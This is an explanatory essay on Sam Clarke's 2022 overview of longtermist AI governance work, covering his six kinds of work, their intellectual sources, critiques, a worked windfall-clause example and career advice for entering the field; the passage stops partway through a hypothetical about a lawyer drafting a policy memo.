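# Sam Clarke's 2022 Overview of Longtermist AI Governance Work

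## What Clarke set out to describe in 2022

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence affects society, and the work of bringing them about. Some people who do this work are mainly worried about the very distant future. On 18 January 2022 Sam Clarke published a short guide to what they do, "The longtermist AI governance landscape: a basic overview". It appeared on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Clarke sorted the work into strategy research, tactics research, policy development, policy advocacy, policy implementation and field-building.

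Clarke has a background in computer science and philosophy. According to a biography on the site of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he researched the main sources of risk from advanced AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, then became strategy manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. The year before the overview, he posted a survey on the ways AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. As of November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page does not list him.

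The overview relies on three ideas. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their choices affect the far future, because so many people may live then. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as such a loss, even if everyone survived it.

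Clarke wrote for people who had limited knowledge of the field. He did not expect the post to help people already in it, but later added a note that some of them had found it useful. For each kind of work, he gave an explanation, examples, some "stories" of how it might do good, and a list of the organisations he knew were doing it.

Clarke acknowledges in a footnote that he adapted his definition of AI governance from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. The funder's version covers the norms, laws and institutions themselves. Clarke added the words "bringing about" before them, so his definition describes an activity that a reader could take up as a job. Longtermist AI governance is the subset of this activity motivated by concern for the very long-term impacts of AI. Clarke noted that it overlaps a good deal with work on governing transformative AI,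 and he guessed that around 60 people were doing longtermist AI governance work.

### From foundational to applied work

Clarke places longtermist AI governance work on a spectrum. At the foundational end, strategy research is the search for high-level goals worth pursuing. Tactics research looks for plans that would achieve those goals, and policy development turns the plans into recommendations that a policymaker or company could act on. Advocates then try to get the recommendations adopted, and civil servants or company staff carry them out. Field-building, which means bringing people into the field or making it more effective, has no fixed place on the spectrum and supplies people to every part of it.

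Clarke acknowledged that the scheme simplifies and that some work will fit more than one category. He also warned against treating the spectrum as a one-way process. Researchers need to ask early whether their results could lead to a politically feasible proposal, and people who draft policy may have to redraft it after advocates learn what officials will accept. One reader asked in the comments for case studies of an idea that had gone from strategy research to implementation, perhaps in climate or nuclear policy, and doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet done so. If that was right, the spectrum in 2022 mostly described how the kinds of work ought to connect, with little precedent in the field.

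### Where the scheme came from

Clarke called the overview his own synthesis and credited EA Forum posts by Allan Dafoe, Luke Muehlhauser and Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies strategies for reducing existential risk.

Clarke took his framework from Convergence. His acknowledgement gives no title, but his terms, and one caveat he repeats almost word for word, suggest that the source is *A case for strategy research*, by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson. The paper describes four levels. Values research asks what to care about, strategy research asks how best to achieve the high-level goal, tactics research asks how to execute the strategy, and implementation follows. Each level takes its input from the one above. A strategist might conclude that competition to build human-level AI needs to ease, and a tactics researcher would then ask how the US and Chinese governments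 could build trust on AI development.

Clarke changed more than he kept. He dropped values research, since longtermism already settles the values for his purposes. He broke up implementation, a catch-all in which Convergence had put both persuading decision-makers and building research capacity, and gave advocacy and field-building categories of their own. He also moved the line between strategy and tactics. For Rozendal and colleagues the task of strategy research is to find the best plans; in Clarke's version strategy research yields goals and the plans belong to tactics. A reader who goes from one post to the other will find the same words with somewhat different contents. Convergence Analysis itself conceded, in a follow-up of January 2020, that the boundary is fuzzy, because every intervention breaks down into smaller steps and somebody has to plan those too. (Rozendal and colleagues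 had also advised against the phrase "AI tactics research", which they thought sounded military. Clarke used it anyway.)

Clarke kept the classification but not the argument it had supported. Rozendal and colleagues had argued that strategy research needed more money and people because nobody yet knew which actions would reduce existential risk and which would backfire. For example, approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching them badly, might make governments less willing to take the subject seriously. One commenter replied that working inside a government, or interviewing its staff, is a safe way to learn a great deal. Rozendal agreed, and said the danger lay in trying to change things without understanding them. The same commenter suspected that this kind of research had already found nearly all the big considerations it could reliably find. In his overview, Clarke takes no side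 on which kind of work deserves priority.

Clarke took his account of what research is good for from Dafoe, GovAI's founder and now a senior director at Google DeepMind. Dafoe (2020), in *AI governance*, assumes that people such as chief executives, generals and heads of state will at some point make the decisions that matter, and that earlier research should produce assets that help them decide well. On the product model of research, the asset is the answer to a specific question, as when a government funds vaccine research to get a vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in by-products: researchers who understand the problem better, experts whom officials trust, and junior people with training and credentials. Dafoe estimated that such by-products account for perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research. He did not show how he derived the number, and he acknowledged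 that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and well defined.

Dafoe's argument for the field-building model rests on the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on things no one could have foreseen, from espionage to the temperaments of the negotiators. Dafoe concluded that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead is almost sure to fail, but that the people who tried to write it will be better prepared when the time comes. He still advised most researchers to aim for good products, because the by-products tend to come from doing serious work. One historical case is weak support for a general rule, but it shows why someone might fund a plan without expecting anyone to use it.

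Clarke used the two models as his "direct" and "indirect" stories for tactics research. The names can mislead, because he still classes research that happens to strengthen the field as research. He reserved "field-building" for work whose sole and explicit purpose is to build the field.

Dafoe's third contribution was the metaphor of a metropolis. He wanted the community to have dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, and feared that it would become an isolated island. He wanted this breadth because he was uncertain what form the danger will take. If it comes from a single superintelligent system, attention should go to the few groups likely to build one. But AI might also do damage more gradually, as a general-purpose technology like electricity, by unsettling nuclear deterrence or making repression easier. The field would then need people who understand deterrence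 and authoritarian states. Clarke compared this metropolis model with a growth model, in which the field builds up a large group of people who already share its aims.

The foundational end of the spectrum is so important because of a problem Muehlhauser described. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, and in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) he explained that he struggled to spend the money well because the funder lacked what he called strategic clarity, or knowledge of which goals are worth pursuing. He was looking for "intermediate goals" that would clearly make a good long-term outcome more likely. After hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field, he found very little agreement on these goals, or even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. In an earlier article, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he had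 called the worst form of this problem "sign uncertainty", in which a funder may not know whether achieving a goal would help or harm. This can eliminate most of the expected value of pursuing it.

A commenter with experience of long-term planning in government, posting as weeatquince, thought the difficulty was overstated. They had seen almost no one try the standard exercises, such as scenario planning or listing candidate goals. They had found it fairly easy to name one goal, that key decision-makers be well equipped when a crisis comes. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private and had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree. He wrote that even making governments smarter about AI policy lacked consensus, though in some cases the objection was only that it would not matter much. The two seem to have applied different standards,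 since a goal that few would call harmful is easy enough to find, but a funder choosing among many uses for its money needs one that would also make a large difference.

Clarke built Muehlhauser's test into his definition of strategy research, whose goals must "clearly increase the odds" of a good outcome. So if research at the foundational end of the spectrum has produced few agreed goals, tactics researchers have little to start from. Clarke recognized this problem but noted that tactics research can be worth doing without a settled goal, because it can help researchers learn, advance their careers, or build an academic field.

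### A field defined by motive

The first objection in the comments was to the word "longtermist". A commenter who otherwise liked the framing pointed out, and Clarke agreed, that many of the examples and organisations Clarke listed were not motivated by longtermism or existential risk. The commenter said that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, or at The Future Society, a policy non-profit, approached these issues as longtermists. Longtermists were more common at DeepMind and OpenAI, but still a minority. Only a few places, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the AI team at Open Philanthropy, were mostly or wholly longtermist.

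This concession matters to anyone using Clarke's numbers, because the figure of 60 counts people by their motive, while the lists name organisations because some of their output looks useful from a longtermist standpoint, whatever their staff's motives. Clarke named at least 19 organisations. Dividing the 60 among them would give about three longtermists each, even before setting aside any who are civil servants or independent academics. He wrote "some people at the following orgs" above the research lists, but the lists for policy development and field-building have no such qualifier, so a newcomer could easily take The Future Society for a longtermist organisation.

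Clarke's figure of 60 people also does not measure how much work was going on. Muehlhauser reported that the vast majority of his AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. He had little choice, because he estimated from survey data that there were only a few thousand longtermists in the world (roughly 40% of some 6,500 active effective altruists). On those figures, Clarke's 60 would be about one in forty of them. Clarke's definition does not specify whose motive counts, so it is unclear whether it includes a study paid for by a longtermist funder but done by an academic who is indifferent to longtermism.

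A deeper doubt is whether the longtermist motive picks out distinct work at all. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Michael Wiebe asked what "longtermist" was adding, since people who care only about the present generation also badly want to avoid extinction. Vasco Grilo replied that this holds only if the risk is high. At less than 1% a century, humanity could expect to last more than 10,000 years, and the danger would barely shorten the lives of anyone alive today. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next hundred years. At that level, a person with no interest in the far future has ample reason to do the same work, so the label distinguishes people most when the estimated risk is low.

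People can also keep the same motive while changing what they work on. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes her sense that longtermists have turned towards AI risks other than extinction. Everyone who did so out of concern for the far future would still satisfy Clarke's definition. Naming the field after its subject, as *Advanced AI Governance* does, avoids some of this problem. That later literature review, on the site of the Institute for Law & AI, sorts research by the problems it clarifies, the options it identifies and the policies it proposes. But a longtermist reader can't tell from such a label where to find like-minded colleagues, which was part of what Clarke's audience wanted to know.

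### Other ways to divide the field

Clarke presented his classification as one view among several and sketched three alternatives at the end of the post.

One could also sort the work by intervention, such as drawing more attention to existential risk in existing policy debates, proposing new tools like international standards, getting governments to fund safety research, or changing how companies behave. This would group related work that the main scheme separates. For example, the overview gives the windfall clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to share extraordinarily large profits, as an example of tactics research. Sorted by intervention, it would belong with efforts to change corporate behaviour, alongside the work of the lawyers and company staff who would have to put it into practice.

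Sorting by geographic hub would show differences in belief and culture. Clarke thought that people in the San Francisco Bay Area focused more on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their designers did not intend, while those in Britain worried about a wider range of sources of risk. Groups in Washington concentrated on US policy and were closer to the capital's culture. The European Union attracted interest because its draft AI law might set standards well beyond Europe. Two people with the same job title could therefore have quite different views of the danger, which a list of kinds of work would not show. Clarke also lists China as a hub but does not describe it.

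The last alternative is to sort the work by "theory of victory", a complete story of how humanity gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Clarke gave no examples, but such a map would separate advocates whom his scheme groups together. Someone who wants AI development to slow down and someone who wants a cautious company to build advanced AI first are both doing policy advocacy in his scheme, although success for one might mean failure for the other. This map would also be the hardest to draw, because the field's veterans agreed on so little.

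## The six kinds of work and how to tell them apart

Clarke's six kinds of work are easiest to tell apart by what they produce, which ranges from a strategy researcher's goals to a civil servant's working policy. For most of the six, Clarke described how the work might help both directly, when somebody uses the result, and indirectly, through its side effects.

### Strategy research and tactics research

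Strategy research looks for goals, and it is often factual research that few outsiders would call strategy. One of Clarke's examples is forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. If it is coming soon, slowly building up a large field of experts looks less promising. If it is very far off, longtermists should probably give AI governance a lower priority. Another is research on how suddenly AI will advance. After a sudden jump, probably only a few actors would matter, and most of the value of governance would come from influencing them.

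Clarke distinguished targeted from exploratory strategy research. Researchers do targeted work to help answer another question that they already know is important. For example, they might estimate how much computation the human brain performs in order to predict when transformative AI will arrive, which affects which goals are worth pursuing. Exploratory work starts without such a precise link. Someone who studies China's industrial policy will probably learn things relevant to several strategic questions, but can't say in advance which ones.

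Strategy research can address narrow questions as well as broad ones, though it is easy to confuse with research on broad questions, especially when it is exploratory. Clarke's examples include a broad question, how the performance of deep learning models changes with their size, and a narrower one, how the performance of large language models does. Research on either can be strategy research, because it can change a forecast and so change what people should aim for. Clarke thought that junior researchers in particular should often choose narrow questions, since they are easier to make progress on.

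The direct case for strategy research is that the field lacks strategic clarity, a problem that troubled Muehlhauser. Clarke cited surveys in which researchers disagreed widely about how large the existential risk from AI is and which scenarios it would come from. The indirect case is that a clear account of the field's goals would attract people to it and help anyone who later has to ask a government for something costly.

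Tactics research, the search for plans, tends to be narrower. One of Clarke's examples is work on AI and antitrust. Companies could break competition law by cooperating on AI development, so the researchers proposed ways to ease this conflict, with the goal of increasing cooperation between the companies building advanced AI. Tactics research can have an impact directly or indirectly, and these two routes correspond to Dafoe's product and field-building models.

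### Policy development, advocacy and implementation

Policy development turns a plan into a specific policy. The people who do it decide exactly what to ask for and how to word it, and they need to know the context well enough to judge what will work. Clarke's examples include a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development. Advocates work out who should make the request, to whom and when. Clarke's clearest example is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that urged governments to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. For implementation, he gave no separate example and listed only the people who do it, such as civil servants and the staff of OpenAI and DeepMind.

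All three kinds of policy work involve more meetings and less solitary thinking than research does. The people doing it have to find out who has authority over a policy, what those people care about, and how to get a group of organisations to endorse the same thing. Clarke wrote that people often go into this work because they think details decide whether a policy succeeds. For example, one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless.

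Clarke also separated government policy from corporate policy, which AI developers and other companies adopt for themselves. His corporate example is a set of recommendations by the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, on how to publish AI research that others might misuse. A think tank that drafts a law has to persuade a legislature to pass it, whereas OpenAI appears on Clarke's lists as both developing and implementing corporate policy, so a proposal there might go through every stage within the company. A later guide, *A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023), made this its main distinction, with separate headings for industry-focused and government-focused work.

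The direct case for policy work is that good policies improve the chances of getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely. The indirect case is that it gives longtermists practice before "crunch time", Muehlhauser's term for a period of 1 to 20 years when people might make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. Clarke did not want longtermists to start learning how policy works only once that period had begun.

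Clarke warned that some policies, even when pursued as practice, could do harm, for example by limiting what later policymakers can do. He preferred general proposals, which build a capacity to deal with many different problems, because nobody knew how AI would develop. The ability to monitor AI development, for example, would help a government in many possible futures. He still supported pushing specific ideas when they were obviously good, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command. His preference for general proposals is sensible, but a government could also misuse the power to monitor AI developers, and Clarke does not discuss how to weigh that risk.

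### Field-building

Clarke's examples of bringing new people into the field include policy fellowships and online courses. His examples of making the field more effective include research agendas and easier ways for senior researchers to hire assistants, though he noted that hiring assistants also brings people in. Field-building helps only through what other people go on to do, so Clarke offered the growth and metropolis models instead of dividing its benefits into direct and indirect ones. He also called field-building the least explored kind of work in his post.

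### One plan followed through the chain

The following example is constructed. The research in it is real, but the company, its board and the adoption are invented.

A strategy researcher who wants to know whether competition between AI developers is dangerous enough to be worth reducing could start with a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains and extends it. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. Each firm also has a degree of "enmity", which is how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A firm with an enmity of 0.8 thinks a rival's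 victory would be 80% as bad as a disaster.

If all the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's best choice of safety is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.4, safety would rise to 0.5. The researcher concludes that weakening the incentive to race is a good goal. The work becomes tactics research when the researcher asks how anyone could weaken that incentive.

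One answer is the Windfall Clause, a promise to share extraordinarily large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes making this promise binding and sets the threshold for a windfall at around 1% of the world's economic output. Bova and colleagues add the promise to the racing model. If the winner must give away a share t of its prize, and firms regard the donation as d times as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity is multiplied by (1 − t)/(1 − td). With a pledge of one half and a d of 0.2, enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the winner's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The winner keeps less of the prize but is more likely to get one, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41. These inputs are made up, and the model assumes that firms cannot earn a windfall without risking disaster.

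The actual order of events differed from the chain. O'Keefe and colleagues gave four policy motives for the clause, none of which was racing: lost jobs, concentrated wealth, a turbulent transition and the need for better norms in the industry. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) came closest in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, where they remarked that sharing the benefits internationally could reduce hostile competition for them. Bova and colleagues found it surprising that a proposal aimed at equity could also make development safer. Clarke nevertheless listed reducing racing as a goal of the clause, alongside reducing inequality. A good plan can therefore exist before anyone has shown which strategic goal it serves best.

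Tactics research turns into policy development when somebody writes a text that a particular company could sign. O'Keefe and colleagues did not write one, and called their illustrative schedule "a first attempt, not the commitment-ready form". Under that schedule, a company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of them.

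The lawyer John Bridge worked in the gap between the plan and a usable contract. Bridge, in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, set out to examine seven jurisdictions, including England, India and Singapore. Bridge asked, among other things, whether directors who signed would breach their duties and whether a company could empty its accounts by paying dividends first. The answers for England were not encouraging. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge warned that courts there are hostile to good-faith clauses and that the recipient of the money might often have no adequate remedy if the company broke its promise. A separate post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, deals with that second point. Here is Clarke's subtle loophole in a real case. But Bridge was writing for lawyers in general, so this is still not quite policy development in Clarke's sense.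 (Bridge shelved the project in 2023.)

The invented company's draft also needs a condition that the original proposal lacked. In Bova and colleagues' version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, because otherwise a firm could benefit from its rivals' promises without making one itself. Bridge was mildly concerned that industry-wide adoption might break competition law, so the drafter may have to return to the tactics research on antitrust before finishing the text.

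Advocacy begins when the text is ready and somebody has to take it to the board. The best argument is probably that the promise costs little today. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. They put the expected present cost of the clause at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave away. They also argued that US courts should judge the promise by that expected cost rather than by the hundreds of billions the firm would owe if it succeeded.

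The advocate must also decide when to ask for the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it urgent to ask early, because a company that already sees a windfall coming will find the promise much more expensive. Bova and colleagues see less urgency. In their model, firms that already know who is ahead often accept a wider range of clauses than firms that don't, because they value the added safety. The advocate has reason not to rely on this result, since it depends on the leading firm believing that disaster is a serious possibility.

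After the board's vote, advocacy ends and implementation starts. Finance staff calculate the company's profits each year as a share of gross world product, lawyers make sure subsidiaries stay within the agreement, and a separate body distributes any money. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments to start well before a windfall so everyone could practise. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits would have required any payment. If the staff find a loophole in the clause, the work returns to policy development.

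### Work that is hard to place

One organization can do several kinds of work, so it is risky to classify work by who does it. In a footnote, Clarke wrote that CSET, a Washington think tank, mostly did tactics research, policy development and advocacy, but he counted its mapping of the semiconductor supply chain as strategy research. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that knowing who makes advanced chips, and who makes the machines that produce them, helps people decide which goals are realistic. For instance, they might learn whether a few countries could control access to the computing power that advanced AI needs.

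However, an official who has already decided to restrict chip exports could use the same map to choose which machines to put on the list, and for that official it is tactics research. The best test is therefore whether the work is supposed to inform a decision about what to aim for or about how to get there. This test works well for targeted research but badly for exploratory research, because the researchers do not yet know which decision their work will inform. Clarke's reading list has the same difficulty, since he sent would-be strategy researchers to a set of open questions and added in a footnote that some of them were really about tactics.

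Technical work is harder still. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with the tools available for enforcing them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. At the time, nobody had a way to check whether a company was training such a model. One proposal was to build chips that report or limit how many computations they perform. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, but there were no evaluations for many risks, and researchers were unsure how far to trust the existing ones.

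A paper proposing such chips fits under tactics research, since it resembles another of Clarke's examples, a report on how AI developers could make their claims about their own work easier to verify. But an engineer who then builds the chip produces neither a plan nor a recommendation, and if no government has yet required the chip, there is no policy to implement. Evaluations can fit almost any category, depending on their purpose. Testing whether a model can deceive people is strategy research if the aim is to estimate how large the risk from AI is, and tactics research if the aim is to find out whether a proposed safety rule is workable. A regulator might run the same test to decide whether a company has complied with the law. Clarke said that not all work would fit neatly into one category, but here a whole profession is hard to place on his spectrum.

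### A map with 17 activities

Less than a month after Clarke's overview, another EA Forum post, *A Map to Navigate AI Governance* (February 2022), divided the field much more finely, into 17 activities connected in three pathways. On the "hard governance" pathway, research and lobbying lead to laws. Regulators and standards bodies then fill in the details, and companies adjust how they develop AI. Inspectors check whether companies have complied, and evaluators sometimes assess whether the policy worked. The other two pathways need no new law. In one, companies agree on norms or standards among themselves, and in the other, a group of employees or investors presses a single company to change.

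One commenter sorted the 17 activities into Clarke's categories. Five of them ended up in more than one place:

| Clarke's category | Activities that fit wholly | Activities that fit partly |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and tactics research | Macro-strategy research; applied research | None |
| Policy development | Designing recommendations; evaluating policy | Standards-setting; industry coalition-building; corporate governance; public relations |
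| Policy advocacy | Advocacy and lobbying; coalition-building inside a company | Industry coalition-building; industry norm-building; public relations |
| Policy implementation | Lawmaking; regulations and executive guidance; enforcement and verification; corporate compliance; quality assurance; managing AI development | Standards-setting; industry norm-building; corporate governance; public relations |
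| Field-building | None | None |

"Implementation" therefore covers all or part of ten activities. It includes the work of a legislator's aide, an engineer on a standards committee, a compliance officer and a government inspector, although their daily work has little in common. The invented windfall agreement would need several of these activities. The board's decision is corporate governance, the annual calculation is compliance, and an outside auditor would be doing verification. Clarke also describes implementation as putting a policy into practice, which leaves out the step of passing a law. A legislator who votes for a bill is therefore doing neither advocacy nor implementation. The commenter solved this by counting lawmaking as implementation.

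The simpler scheme does have advantages. It includes field-building, which the map leaves out because it goes beyond the usual meaning of AI governance. The map separates big-picture research from work on specific topics, while Clarke separates research on goals from research on plans. The commenter suspected that Clarke's distinction was more useful for deciding what to work out first, since people need to know the larger goals before they can choose the smaller ones. The six categories also apply more easily across countries. The map is based mainly on experience in Europe, the United States and international bodies, and comes with a warning that some of its descriptions would not fit elsewhere. For example, lobbying works differently in China.

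Another commenter thought the map's 17 activities underplayed the media, because the map treated journalists and artists as people for companies and campaigners to influence, not as people with their own aims. Newspaper owners can shape policy in several countries at once, and films such as *The Terminator* have affected how the public and policymakers imagine AI. One of the map's authors replied that they had not seen the media have much direct influence on AI governance, and that scandals about Facebook had changed policymakers' minds about AI only because lobbyists and advisers kept bringing them up. The author added that such influence is hard to steer. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, for example, helped start the American consumer movement but also provoked a memorandum urging businesses to organise against it. Clarke's scheme counts a journalist who campaigns for a law as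 an advocate, but has no category for one who reports a scandal and leaves others to make use of it.

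## Using the overview to enter the field and find a role

Some newcomers thanked Clarke for the overview. One commenter, "very new to AI governance", wrote that *The longtermist AI governance landscape* had helped them a lot in seeing what was out there. The post has about 170 points on the EA Forum, though points measure approval, not use. By October 2025, 19 other posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, which share many readers, had linked to it, eight of them in 2022. Italian and Japanese translations appeared in 2023. The Italian title starts with the word for "optional", so that translation was probably optional reading for a course.

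The overview has had a minor part in teaching materials. *How can I work on AI policy?*, a page on an AI-safety question-and-answer site, lists it among eight starting points and describes it as an overview of research directions, although four of Clarke's six kinds of work are not research. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's record of a course, lists it as one of four readings for a 45-minute unit on defining the field. The unit was in week 9, which was part of a project track on field-building. The eight weeks of core reading did not include the overview, but they included a later post by Clarke on hiring.

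Two career posts from 2025 also link to the overview. In *Don’t Say “I Want to Work In AI Policy”*, henryj (2025) tells undergraduates that the phrase means little until they choose a part of the policy process, which runs from ideas through advocacy to enforcement. For a fuller account of those parts, the post recommends "a good intro", which is almost certainly Clarke's overview. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) wants job-seekers to know what the various organisations do. That post links to the overview and to a newer online map but discusses neither, so gergo probably meant them as background reading.

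This use is modest, comes mostly from people already close to effective altruism, and doesn't show that the overview helped anyone get a job. Use may also be declining. *Want to upskill in AI policy?* (2026), a list of 57 resources from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes none of Clarke's posts.

### What the overview left out

Clarke wrote in the comments that he would have liked to describe how much effort was going into each kind of work, what the biggest gaps were, and what kinds of people might suit it, but he had not had time. Without this information, readers may come away from the overview persuaded that policy development matters, but they can't learn from it whether the field is short of people to do that work or whether they would be good at it.

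Clarke (2023) partly filled the gap in June of that year with *Some talent needs in AI governance*, which reported on semi-structured interviews with people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and on conversations with two people about technical work. He said only that the number of employers was small, and a reader who asked for the number got no reply. Elsewhere he said he had spent about five hours talking to people who were hiring.

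All the employers wanted people to do policy development. Opportunities to get useful policies adopted were becoming more common, but few people could take advantage of them. The work needs someone who can judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and who knows how a particular government or company would carry it out. Clarke gave a template for how concrete a proposal should be. It covers the office that should act, the legal authority it should use, the rule it should make, the technical details of that rule, what might go wrong, and how to limit the damage.

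Some AI companies also wanted people who could build agreement among their own staff. On the technical side, too few researchers could take on badly defined questions. An organisation can pay an outside engineer to answer a clear question, but the job often includes working out what to ask.

Clarke also reported complaints that junior researchers often knew too few facts, such as how a legislature makes decisions in practice or how the United States had regulated cybersecurity, and that some wrote poorly. They could spend too much time on "context", meaning who is doing what in AI governance and why. Employers valued this less because it is easy to learn. This finding counts against the overview's usefulness, since much of it lists who does what.

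The interviews left out governments, which do much of the implementation. One commenter thought that people in AI safety underrated jobs in official bodies such as the OECD, and another asked whether Clarke had considered the civil service and the US Congress. A third pointed out that someone well qualified to develop policy in Britain might be poorly qualified to do so in India or Finland. The findings are best read as what a few employers close to Clarke's own community wanted in mid-2023.

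### From kinds of work to aptitudes

In his other June 2023 post, Clarke discusses who would suit the work. He divides the field into "aptitudes", each a kind of work and the skills that make someone good at it. He says in the introduction that there are eight, but he describes seven. He does not match them to his earlier categories, so the last column below is an approximate comparison.

| Aptitude | What the work involves | Nearest category in the overview |
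|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy | Investigating open-ended questions, often without an established method | Strategy research |
| Policy development | Turning a goal into a concrete proposal | Tactics research and policy development |
| Well-scoped research | Answering a clearly defined question | Strategy or tactics research |
| Distillation | Explaining existing ideas clearly | Field-building, in part |
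| Public communications | Informing researchers, officials or the public about AI | Policy advocacy, in part |
| Political and bureaucratic work | Reaching an influential position in or near a government or AI company | Policy advocacy and implementation |
| Management and mentorship | Directing people and helping them improve | No single category |

The meaning of "policy development" broadened between 2022 and 2023. In the overview, it starts from a plan that tactics researchers have already made. In the aptitudes post, it starts from a goal, such as better coordination between leading AI companies, so it includes much of what Clarke called tactics research. The term is just as broad in the interviews. Someone who read them with the old definition in mind might conclude that employers had no use for tactics researchers, when those employers were asking for people who could do both jobs.

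The aptitudes divide research in a way that is more useful for choosing a career. Two people can both do strategy research even if one enjoys choosing the question and the other works best when someone else has already chosen it. But Clarke acknowledged leaving out grantmaking and field-building, so a reader drawn to field-building gets no help. He was also less confident about the practical aptitudes, because most of his work had been foundational research. Neither post estimates how many people do each kind of work.

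### What employers have wanted since

By 2025 some of the advice about context had reversed. gergo had talked to dozens of experienced professionals who took an introductory course, applied for jobs and were rejected early without explanation, sometimes for positions more junior than their old ones. gergo thought many had the skills but lacked context. The post uses that word more broadly than Clarke did, to cover the field's concepts, history and disagreements as well as its organisations.

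The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Clarke passed on a warning for junior researchers, while gergo advised mid-career professionals, and both thought that newcomers could learn context quickly. gergo also expected context to matter less in specialist areas such as information security than in big-picture strategy or management. Clarke's evidence is stronger in one respect, because he asked employers what they wanted, whereas gergo had to infer the reasons for rejections that came without feedback.

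One employer, David Kristoffersson, did reply. He co-wrote the strategy-research paper that Clarke appears to have drawn on, and said that as a hiring manager he did not care whether applicants knew the community's vocabulary, but wanted them to have thought seriously about the risks from AI and to believe that advanced AI might come fairly soon. Another commenter blamed prejudice against older applicants and people without left-leaning politics, but a man who had just turned 50 replied that he had not experienced ageism.

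Many of these jobs may never be advertised. gergo guessed that 30–50% of paid roles go to people employers find through referrals, volunteering or small contracts. A commenter, Conor Barnes, put the share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. If these impressions are roughly right, a newcomer needs work to show people as well as a list of vacancies. Brundage, in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, calls written output "the currency of AI policy", because no formal credential can assure an employer that someone will add value.

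More recent advice puts more weight on implementing policies. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. Its example is the opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove deaths up. *The US AI policy landscape*, also from 80,000 Hours, adds that demand for capable people is growing rapidly and that too few have both technical and policy expertise. This matches what Clarke heard in 2023, but both guides give career advisers' judgement, without counts of vacancies or applicants.

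A newcomer who searches for "AI governance jobs" may find a growing profession that has little to do with the one Clarke described. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) also describes a shortage of people ready to do the work, but it is about professionals in privacy, law and compliance who help organisations use AI responsibly.

### A lawyer and an engineer

Two hypothetical readers of the overview can each spare about twenty hours. One is a commercial lawyer in California who has drafted contracts for six years, and the other is a machine-learning engineer who trains language models. henryj recommends an even shorter start, which is to spend an hour doing what the job would involve and see whether you hate it.

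The lawyer is drawn to policy development because their job already involves closing loopholes. They clearly have the aptitude for well-scoped legal research and careful drafting, but they have never had to decide whether a rule is worth having. A trial that consisted only of drafting would not test whether they can do that.

A better one is a four-page memo proposing one amendment to SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks. The lawyer uses the first two pages to argue that the change would do more good than harm, and follows Clarke's template in the rest. The lawyer then sends the memo to two people who work on AI law and asks whether they would use it.

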